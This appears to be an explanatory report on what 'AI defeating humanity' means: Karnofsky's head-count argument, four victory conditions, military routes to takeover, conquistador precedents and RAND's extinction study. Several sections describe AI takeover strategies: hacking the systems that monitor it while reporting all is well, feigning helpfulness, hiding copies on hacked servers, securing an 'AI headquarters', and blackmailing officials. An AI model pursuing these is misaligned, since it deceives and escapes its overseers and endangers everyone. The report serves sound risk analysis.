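# What Counts as AI Defeating Humanity

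## What do writers mean when they say AI could defeat humanity?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built and used them. The worry dates back at least to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing cited when he wrote about machines taking control, in a piece published after his death (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, two other founding figures of computing, raised the same concern, and recent progress in AI has revived it. Experts now disagree about how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. Some find human extinction plausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour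 in time.

Writers use "defeat", "takeover" and "loss of control" for very different outcomes. Some mean that humanity loses a war or that everyone dies. Others mean that people survive but can no longer correct AI systems, switch them off, or take back the power they have handed over.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, is the best-known argument that AI could win without being any cleverer than skilled people. Karnofsky had spent much of his career on aid to people in poor countries, and the essay partly explains why he turned to speculative technologies instead. He defines defeat to mean that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". This excludes AI that subtly manipulates people or leaves them less informed. He also sets aside mass unemployment, propaganda and other social ills. He thinks these are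 real concerns, but he would not have changed his work over them, because civilisation has come through world wars and drastic changes in how people live without seeming close to collapse.

Karnofsky's essay is about whether an attack would succeed, and leaves the question of why AI systems might attack to other posts. He asks the reader to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He points out that very few things on Earth could end civilisation even if they tried, so building one more would be a cause for concern even before anybody had a theory of its motives. Such theories belong to the study of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the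 researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems have a motive and that they cooperate with one another. He relies on their cooperation to answer the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AI, so that none of these systems could bring down civilisation alone. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is right if AIs from rival developers take the same side. If they do not, the totals show very little about whether AI could win. A reader can therefore accept all the essay's claims about numbers and still doubt that such an alliance would ever form.

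### The head-count argument

The older argument was based on superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited such a system with "cognitive superpowers" that would let it improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan better than any human and invent weapons cheap and strong enough to overpower armies. Karnofsky repeats the list, then tries to make the argument without it. He assumes only human-level AI, which can do roughly any work a skilled person could do through a computer, and asks how many copies of it could run at once.

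His sums start from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who forecast how much computing power such a system would need by comparison with living brains. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, as a single program. Training it (the long computation that produces the program) takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Running it takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training is by far the larger expense, much as Microsoft spent a great deal to develop Windows and a customer spends little to run it. The machines that did the training are still there when it ends, so whoever controls them can use them to run copies:

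10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

Those 300 million years of running time would be enough to run 300 million copies for one year each. Karnofsky writes of "several hundred million" copies. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. He puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, or 65% of 7.9 billion people, so the copies would equal roughly 5 to 10% of it.

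This 2022 estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, so it doesn't describe what today's data centres could run. The result depends only on the ratio between the computation needed to train the AI and the computation needed to run each copy. Karnofsky set the running requirement at a tenth of Cotra's central figure, and the training requirement at about ten times the computation that Cotra's central forecast made available by 2036. He adds that her central assumptions would yield even more copies, as would a later arrival date. The estimate would fall sharply if training needed much less computation. If it took only 10²⁷ operations and the running requirement stayed the same, there would be about 300,000 copies, which is the workforce of a very large company and far smaller than that of a rival civilisation. The estimate also assumes that the developer owns its machines or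 can raise the same money a second time, though a firm with the first human-level AI would probably find lenders.

Karnofsky treats the first few hundred million copies as a starting point. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more hardware. They can also research how to run AI more efficiently, so that more copies fit on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and together they might make up a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He thinks people would have reason to worry about the AI copies, just as they would about those humans.

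Large numbers would not be enough for AIs to defeat humanity, since people can unplug servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but describes how they might recruit human allies, protect some of their servers and build weapons. His arithmetic covers only the size of the AI labour force, and the rest of his case depends on what that labour force could do before anyone stopped it. Still, the smaller claim matters because, if it holds, AI could be dangerous before any machine can outthink everyone.

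Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dispute the label "human-level." They expect weak AI to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AI to fall well outside the human range. They also think AI is unlikely to stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists. On their view, AI would pass quickly through the stage Karnofsky describes, if it reached that stage at all. This doesn't weaken his conclusion, because a more capable system would presumably find defeating humanity easier, but the population of AIs he counts may never exist in the form he assumes.

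### Four victory conditions

Karnofsky's three verbs describe very different outcomes. AI systems that killed everyone would have to manage without human technicians. Enslaving people makes sense only while their labour is useful. Containment would leave people alive, perhaps in comfort, but with no say in what happens outside the area where they are confined. Because Karnofsky joins the three with "or", he needs only one of them to be achievable, so showing that AI could not kill everyone does not refute him. An argument that AI could contain people also gives no reason to expect extinction. Elsewhere in the essay he describes defeat without these verbs, as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely" and as a world that runs according to whatever goals the AIs happen to have.

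In this report, a victory condition is the state of affairs that a writer treats as AI having defeated humanity. Four victory conditions cover most of the literature.

Conquest means AI systems overpowering humanity's combined armed forces or taking command of them. Two examples are Karnofsky's test, an attack that succeeds against the combined forces of the entire world, and the last of Bostrom's superpowers.

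Extermination means that AI systems bring about the death of every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this outcome in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim is also familiar in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists fourteen chains from twelve speakers under the heading that misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. But that heading covers cases where the AI "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity" and the result is extinction or catastrophic harm, so some of the outcomes it calls elimination would leave people alive.

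Escape from correction means that people can no longer stop, retrain or replace the AI systems in question and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Policy documents usually call it loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly, with "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both cases where AI systems undermine control measures and cases where people passively give control away.

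Irreversible control means that AI systems hold so much computing, industry, force or institutional power that people could not take it back, even if they all agreed to try. Joe Carlsmith describes something close to this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he warns that humans could end up permanently disempowered relative to power-seeking systems they built. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that AI would need to hold fairly little, because a smarter system need only capture a few critical levers of power, after which society's own means of coordination would work in its favour.

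| Victory condition | What it requires | Do people survive? | Do people still govern? | A writer who assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | AI systems overpower the world's combined armed forces or take command of them | Open: the victors could spare people or kill them | No | Karnofsky, Cold Takes |
| Extermination | AI systems bring about the death of every human being | No | No | Yudkowsky and Soares |
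| Escape from correction | People lose, with no realistic way back, the ability to stop, retrain or replace the AI systems in question | Possibly, and at first probably yes | Perhaps, in matters those systems do not touch | Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Irreversible control | AI systems hold so much computing, industry, force or institutional power that a united humanity could not take it back | Possibly, even in comfort | No, or in name only | Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* |

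The conditions overlap, and a single disaster could meet all four, but each can occur without some of the others. An AI system could escape correction by keeping copies of itself on hidden servers while people still controlled every army and parliament. A pathogen could kill a population without any fighting. AI might gain irreversible control without an attack if people handed over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until they had no practical way to take them back.

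Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe that last route in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and their distinctions are why the table needs separate columns for survival and government. They distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and both from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the course of civilisation for good. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people lived, and the survivors might rebuild. People could also be permanently disempowered without anyone dying, even while they prospered. Each outcome therefore needs its own evidence. Extinction is the hardest to establish, because people are scattered across the globe and some depend on infrastructure less than others. A process that wrecked every major institution would need some further mechanism to kill those who remained.

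The word "takeover" also leaves open whether humanity survives. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding power gained through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. He treats the number of deaths as a separate question that arises only after the AIs have won, and guesses that a takeover would have around a 25% chance of ending in literal extinction. He finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, a view that makes conquest and extermination look like one event.

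The meaning of "loss of control" also varies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed published definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ over whether people could ever regain control and how capable the AI must be. Their own scale reserves its top grade, "strict" loss of control, for maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction, and excludes disempowerment as too uncertain. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by contrast, recovery could be impossible without humanity going extinct, and the outcomes could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A reader of both might reasonably wonder whether "loss of control" includes a world where humanity survives but is no longer in charge.

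Other writers have used Karnofsky's definition in different senses. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), separates three ways in which AI could disempower people. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, including the means to get food and shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales cites Karnofsky for the third, which could happen without anyone being killed, enslaved or contained. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the definition when describing the camp that expects superintelligent AI to escape human control, although Karnofsky wrote much of his essay to show that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent.

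## Would AI have to win a war?

Conquest is the victory condition that most resembles an ordinary war. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo says he thinks small forces have taken over large societies without a godlike advantage, by winning allies one fight at a time. He rejects the common picture in which an AI starts in a laboratory with almost no resources and has to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which it could do only through godlike intelligence or some unstoppable invention.

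### How large a lead AI would need

Nick Bostrom calls the winning position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or anything else that matters that is big enough for "complete world domination". Whoever held it could set up what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the dominant party may need to be safe from any present or future attack.

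Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his reasons for thinking that one project could get there. What counts is the gap between the leading project and the next. In past technology races the leader has been a few months to a few years ahead, which sounds modest. But the value of a head start depends on how fast capability is growing, and a simple formula shows how much:

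leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every two years, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Bostrom thinks growth may accelerate during the final climb to superintelligence, so a project that began its climb slightly late could still be far behind when the leader got there. The gap would also widen if ideas spread slowly, and it would narrow if governments seized the winnings.

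He also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats those years as a chance at world government that the country did not take. Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether the chance was real. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Another said that a government offered even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline, while an AI that was not averse to risk might accept.

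Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, dissented in the same post. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain most by selling them, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. The leading AI companies now spend far more than that, so they would need a smaller jump. One reader objected that a project would need to outproduce only the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that a firm that grew so rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize anyone else's. He accepts that a very fast change, especially an unexpected one, could produce a decisive advantage. For example, if AI research ability suddenly became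 the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

An AI could do terrible harm well short of the domination discussed so far. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) therefore proposes a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and kill ten million people or more. An AI could reach this threshold with one dangerous skill, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Sotala notes that a person with ordinary human intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war.

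Sotala argues that an AI with only a major advantage might attack before it had a decisive one, because a rival AI could act first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts today. A year's preparation would raise that to 60%, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will have moved by then and shut it out. Its chance if it waits is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several such AIs break out and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Disaster can therefore happen with much less than a decisive advantage, but the AIs in that scenario lose, and even an AI that killed fifty million people before going offline would not have conquered humanity.

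### Routes to military superiority

An AI that did mean to win a war could try to out-produce human forces, seize their weapons, win over their commanders, or invent better weapons. These strategies differ a good deal in how much the AI would need at the start.

Out-producing human forces is the most demanding way for AI to win. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes physical industry growing in three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots run factories by themselves, and finally nanotechnology arrives. Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to begin after the rapid improvement of AI itself and to be slower at first. In Forethought's newsletter version, they write that many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster build-up would let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

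Robot production is starting from a low base. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, by far the most of any country in Vision of Humanity's comparison, and two leading Chinese makers of humanoid robots each sold a little over 5,000 in 2025. Going from ten thousand capable robots to ten million takes ten doublings. That would take a decade at one doubling a year, leaving plenty of time to notice, but only ten weeks at one doubling a week, a pace Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives a reason to doubt the ten-week figure, at least initially. Factories would have to be built and some components would run out before others, so production would lag behind even if AI's abilities jumped overnight.

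AI systems could avoid most of this by taking over weapons that people build and that already run on software. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described how this might happen. AI systems able to hack the computers used to train, monitor and restrict them could disable those controls while still reporting that all was well. Governments would see a technology that worked and keep expanding it, until a largely automated military ignored an order.

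Shulman thinks rivalry would lead a government to build such a force. A country a year or two ahead of the others can hold off on building robot armies that might later overthrow it. When the race is close, each side fears being helpless against the other and accepts the risk. In October 2025 Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez that most drones were still remote-controlled, and that he expected it to take decades before war moved faster than humans could think. But he saw the same competitive pressure pushing militaries to hand control to machines.

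A third possibility is to influence the people who give the orders. AI systems could bribe or blackmail officials, offer technology to a government that cooperates, or give advice so good that nobody wants to overrule it. Sotala imagines Google following the strategic advice of an AI that remains officially confined. The AI's suggestions, and some code it has written to sabotage competitors, make Google the dominant power on Earth without a battle.

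The last route is new weapons, which need not be exotic. Kokotajlo suggests a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when the bullet will hit, so a soldier can wave it round a corner without looking. Pathogens are at the other extreme, and Shulman singles them out because designing one depends more on scientific skill than on stocks of equipment. An AI could keep armies at a distance by threatening to release a pathogen, without ever doing so.

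Nuclear weapons complicate all of these plans. Nikita Lalwani, formerly of the US National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI's boost to economies and conventional forces matters less for global security than whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. They were discussing rivalry between states, but the point also applies to a conflict with AI. An AI with ten million robots would still face governments able to destroy its factories, unless it could find and disable their missiles or had taken over the people and software that launch them. Governments would also have no target for retaliation against copies of the AI hidden on other people's servers.

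### Securing a base

Every route except persuasion exposes AI systems to attack before they are ready. Karnofsky addresses this problem in an appendix to his Cold Takes essay. By default, he expects companies to run enormous numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and to use them in corporate decisions and military equipment. In the meantime, the AI systems mostly behave, like a discontented population that avoids doomed local revolts and waits until everyone can rise together. If their intentions became obvious, people could bomb or disconnect the few places where most of the servers are. So the AI systems first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without risk of being shut down.

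He offers several ways to get one. Human allies could rent the buildings and machines, so the authorities would see only a legal business with human owners. The AI systems could exploit security holes in a company's servers and make it look as if they were earning money for the company. If they already operated drones in large numbers, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. They could also gain further options by threatening a head of state or a chief executive.

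Once established, the headquarters earns money and buys more computing power and factories. It also gains enough destructive power and human allies that states hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today. Outsiders would know that the AI systems there wanted autonomy and did some unethical things, but the scale of the danger could stay unclear. There might be several bases, some underground and some hidden inside other people's data centres. The AI systems in them design weapons and help manufacture robots with secret back doors. When the offensive begins, AI systems elsewhere join in, and people can get little use from their own servers and machines.

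Karnofsky also considers a cautious world that runs very few human-level AIs. A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto hacked servers, recruit a few people and rent more hardware under cover of, say, a trading firm. Because so few AIs were running, a great deal of computing power would be idle and available for it to use.

This argument depends heavily on the comparison with small countries, which is weaker than it looks. States leave small countries alone partly because those countries have allies and legal standing, and because no one believes they intend to take over the planet. A government convinced that the AIs at a headquarters intended to do so would accept far heavier losses to destroy it. The plan therefore relies on governments remaining unsure of the AIs' intentions until the deterrent is in place. That could happen, since governments have often argued for years about a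 hostile neighbour's intentions.

Switching off the servers may not be a practical way to stop a rogue AI. Joshua Keating writes in Vox that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that killing a rogue system that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Michael Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examined three drastic responses: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found that none of the three was reliable and that the collateral damage could be catastrophic. Governments would also need to identify the attacker. This emerged as a key need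 before countries could shape a response in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, where participants acted as senior US security officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Vermeer's paper deals with an AI that has already spread around the globe, which is the hardest case for an off switch. Shulman concedes in the interview with Patel that the switch is a real defence earlier on. The giant server farms are few and easy to find, and people could physically destroy them until the AI systems had machinery that no longer depended on humans, or had control of human society. Shulman concludes that well-placed AI systems would have good reason to stay put and appear helpful while people paid for the electricity and built more chips. People might then see no reason to use the switch, in which case it would not protect them.

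### What small conquering forces depended on

The main evidence that a weaker party can conquer a stronger one comes from the early sixteenth century. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three commanders who defeated far larger societies within a few years of one another. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for the king of Portugal.

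| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | From 1532; full control by 1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500 at landing, about 1,000 at the last assault | 168 at landing | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors | Some Inca generals, then a puppet emperor | Allies gained from local conflicts |
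| Disease | Smallpox during the war | Plague under way when he arrived | No part in the outcome |
| What he won | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Strategic ports, not the empires behind them |

The conquistadors had better technology than their enemies, though not by a wide margin. The Spaniards' early guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Afonso sometimes faced enemies with more cannon than he had. Kokotajlo attributes the rest of the conquistadors' success to strategy and diplomacy. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, and both exploited local resentments. By the last assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, at most about one in eighty of Cortés's soldiers was Spanish. The Spaniards waited until after the victory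 to break their treaties and subjugate their allies too.

The usual objection is that disease explains these conquests. When readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the period. The Portuguese case supports his decision, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in it, although the Portuguese also won less than the other conquerors.

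J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, reads the same period quite differently. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that the military innovations usually credited for Europe's expansion were absent from its expeditions overseas. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans spread mainly by finding local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. His book *Empires of the Weak*, according to the publisher's summary carried by the London Review Bookshop, adds disease in the Americas and a supremacy at sea that Europeans won by default, because the great land powers cared little about maritime war or trade. On this account the Portuguese in Asia took a position that the Mughals and the Ming did not much want, which falls short of conquering them. A weak AI among strong states might also take a position they did not much want, and make itself useful without provoking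 anyone.

Kokotajlo and Sharman agree about local allies, and an AI would have plenty of potential ones. Governments have rivals, and a faction that was losing a war might accept an AI's help without much scrutiny. Kokotajlo expects that a takeover might look more like one human side beating another with the help of AI advisers, who somehow end up in charge, than like humans fighting robots. Modern factions have the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's chief allies, as a warning, but it is hard to say how much that would influence a general who expected to lose within days.

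Disease could help an AI much as it helped the Spaniards in Mexico. Smallpox killed people on all sides and threw the country into chaos, but the Spaniards were largely immune. Software is immune to all pathogens, and an AI could exploit a natural pandemic or cause one. However, a pandemic would also harm the technicians and power workers who kept the AI running, a problem the conquistadors did not have to the same degree.

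The analogy is inexact in other ways, some of which favour people. The Aztecs had not built Cortés, could not inspect his thinking or retrain him, and did not supply his food and weapons from the beginning. AI systems start out wholly dependent on the society they would have to conquer. But Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, while an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about the governments and armies it faced. Failed expeditions are also easy to forget. Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties wandered the Americas, found little and starved, and said the same very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

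### Rival AIs and rival states

The balance-of-power objection relies on rival AIs keeping one another in check, and Karnofsky's reply holds only if they cooperate instead. The conquistadors cooperated badly, but Europeans still won. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru, and a rival commander tried to stop Afonso from taking Malacca. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another.

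That inference holds only if AIs have something in common that sets them against people. The Spaniards shared a language, a king and the prospect of plunder. In his conversation with Patel, Shulman suggests that AIs trained in similar ways may end up with similar reasons to want control, and that each could recognise when the others were ready to act. Many safety plans use one AI to police another, and those plans fail if both AIs want control. Hacking could have the same effect, since whoever subverts a rival's AI no longer has to persuade it.

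Grace describes the opposite possibility, in which all the copies of an AI together outperform the rest of humanity but hold no decisive advantage, because different owners control them and they do not act as a unit. She notes that technologies usually turn out this way. The balance-of-power objection is therefore a good one as long as a large share of the world's AI remains obedient to people with differing interests. It no longer works if most systems share the same flaw, which nobody can yet rule out. A balance between states is an even weaker safeguard because, in Shulman's account, the same rivalry that stops one government from dominating another leads both to build automated armies.

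### Taking command without fighting

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, explains that in a military coup, some people inside the military direct it to take power. They do not have to defeat the army because they are using it. An AI that controlled an automated force's software, or the few people whose orders the force follows, could take power in the same way without a shot being fired.

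It should count as conquest if AI systems take command of humanity's armed forces without fighting them, because a general whose tanks no longer respond is as beaten as one whose tanks have been destroyed. An AI has taken command if military units would obey it over a president who gave them the opposite order. If they would obey the president, the AI is only advising, even if people have rarely disagreed with it. People who slowly get used to accepting its advice may lose the ability to refuse, but that is a different route to defeat.

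An AI that seized the government of the United States or China would still face rival states. Other governments would keep their own armies, and some would keep nuclear weapons. To conquer humanity, the AI would have to take control of those forces too, or frighten those governments into giving way. It would not have to win a war to do this, but it would need enough force that the remaining governments judged a war not worth starting.

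## Could AI win by killing everyone?

Killing everyone would remove the risk of rebellion that an AI would still face if it had only frightened the last independent governments into giving way. Many people also take "doom" to mean extinction, although experts use the word loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI insiders share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who both put p(doom) at 20% may therefore disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

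### Almost everyone and everyone

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which they define as a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and institutions that sustain today's global civilisation. A collapse becomes irreversible when people permanently lose the ability to build a viable future, even one unlike the present. The death toll alone does not determine this, since two disasters could kill equal numbers of people but leave only one group of survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild.

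Some definitions of killing everyone allow for a few survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters debated the odds of various catastrophes, counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which means more than 99.9999% of roughly eight billion people would be dead. The threshold makes sense for a forecasting question because nobody could count the last few survivors, but 5,000 people might be enough to repopulate the planet.

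Killing those last few thousand would be the hardest step, because by then they would probably know about the danger and be hiding from it. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, forecasters in the tournament pointed to the large populations that already live in remote and harsh places. An AI might not bother to pursue the survivors, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild.

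An extinction argument therefore has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail, a gap that Sienicki and Sienicki express as a conditional probability. In simplified form:

P(extinction through a disaster) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance that somebody survives if the disaster happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both see a 10% chance of an AI disaster that wrecks civilisation. If one puts Q at 99% and the other at 50%, their estimates of the chance of extinction are 0.1% and 5%, a fiftyfold difference, even though they agree on the chance of disaster. Q also needs a time limit, because a small group might survive the first ten years and die out in the following hundred.

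### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. It starts from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and then tries to disprove it. A collapse of society does not count as extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the project, which he proposed.

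The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate climate change. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population, but the team thought higher lethality was possible in principle. The main obstacle to extinction was that isolated communities would cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but a deliberate effort to heat the planet much further might.

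Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for AI, though not impossible. The study's own findings, which Tim Hinchliffe quotes in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, are more mixed. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule them out. It called deliberate climate change a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute. The study therefore weakened its own hypothesis, which is easy to miss in the magazine article. The team also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so even a viable group of survivors might die out.

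The study concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing, and the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it are gone. Vermeer expects the attempt to fail if any of these is missing, though he thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

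The requirement that somebody intend extinction is the most open to dispute. According to the RAND study, extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless somebody was seeking it. Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides by whether a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intended them, and have a separate category for those that nobody intended, such as deaths that follow as a side effect of industrial progress. RAND's three scenarios don't include a gradual process of that kind, so the study gives no evidence on whether one could end in extinction.

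The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its first objection is that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods chosen by people much less clever than it. That is a fair complaint about any list of threats, but it also makes it almost impossible to test the claim that extinction is hard. In the comments, a reader asked for one concrete strategy that RAND had overlooked.

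The group's second objection is better. Those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. When German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The group oversimplifies the Dutch example, since the figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the bombing, and Allied armies freed the country five years later. But a conquered planet would have no allies to free it, so the group's sequence of takeover first and extinction later is believable.

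If AIs defeat humanity first and then kill everyone, the killing does not help them win. Whether AIs that had already won would let people live is a separate question, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would not. But an AI that killed everyone slowly would still have to run its own machines afterwards.

### What AI would need in order to outlive us

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Karnofsky used for his head count, proposes a milestone to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that people argue over whether AI has already reached it. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with enough chips, robots and industry to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would be "taking themselves down with us".

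| Task | Work the AIs would have to do | When failure would begin to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Stay powered | Run power stations and the grid, and repair whatever breaks | Within days or weeks |
| Keep computers running | Maintain buildings and cooling, and replace failed parts | Within months |
| Make new chips | Mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them | When the existing chips wear out, after about five to seven years |
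| Grow | Build data centres, power sources and more robots | Once better software can squeeze no more copies onto the same machines |
| Last for centuries | Find new materials and energy, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms | Over decades or longer |

The chip lifetime in the table comes from AI Impacts, a research group that made a similar argument before Cotra did. It was responding to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth falls over dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, and that with today's infrastructure, killing everyone would be suicide for the AI. Chip-making depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key firms at each step. Engineers at these firms learned much of what they know on the job, and other organisations have struggled to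 copy that knowledge.

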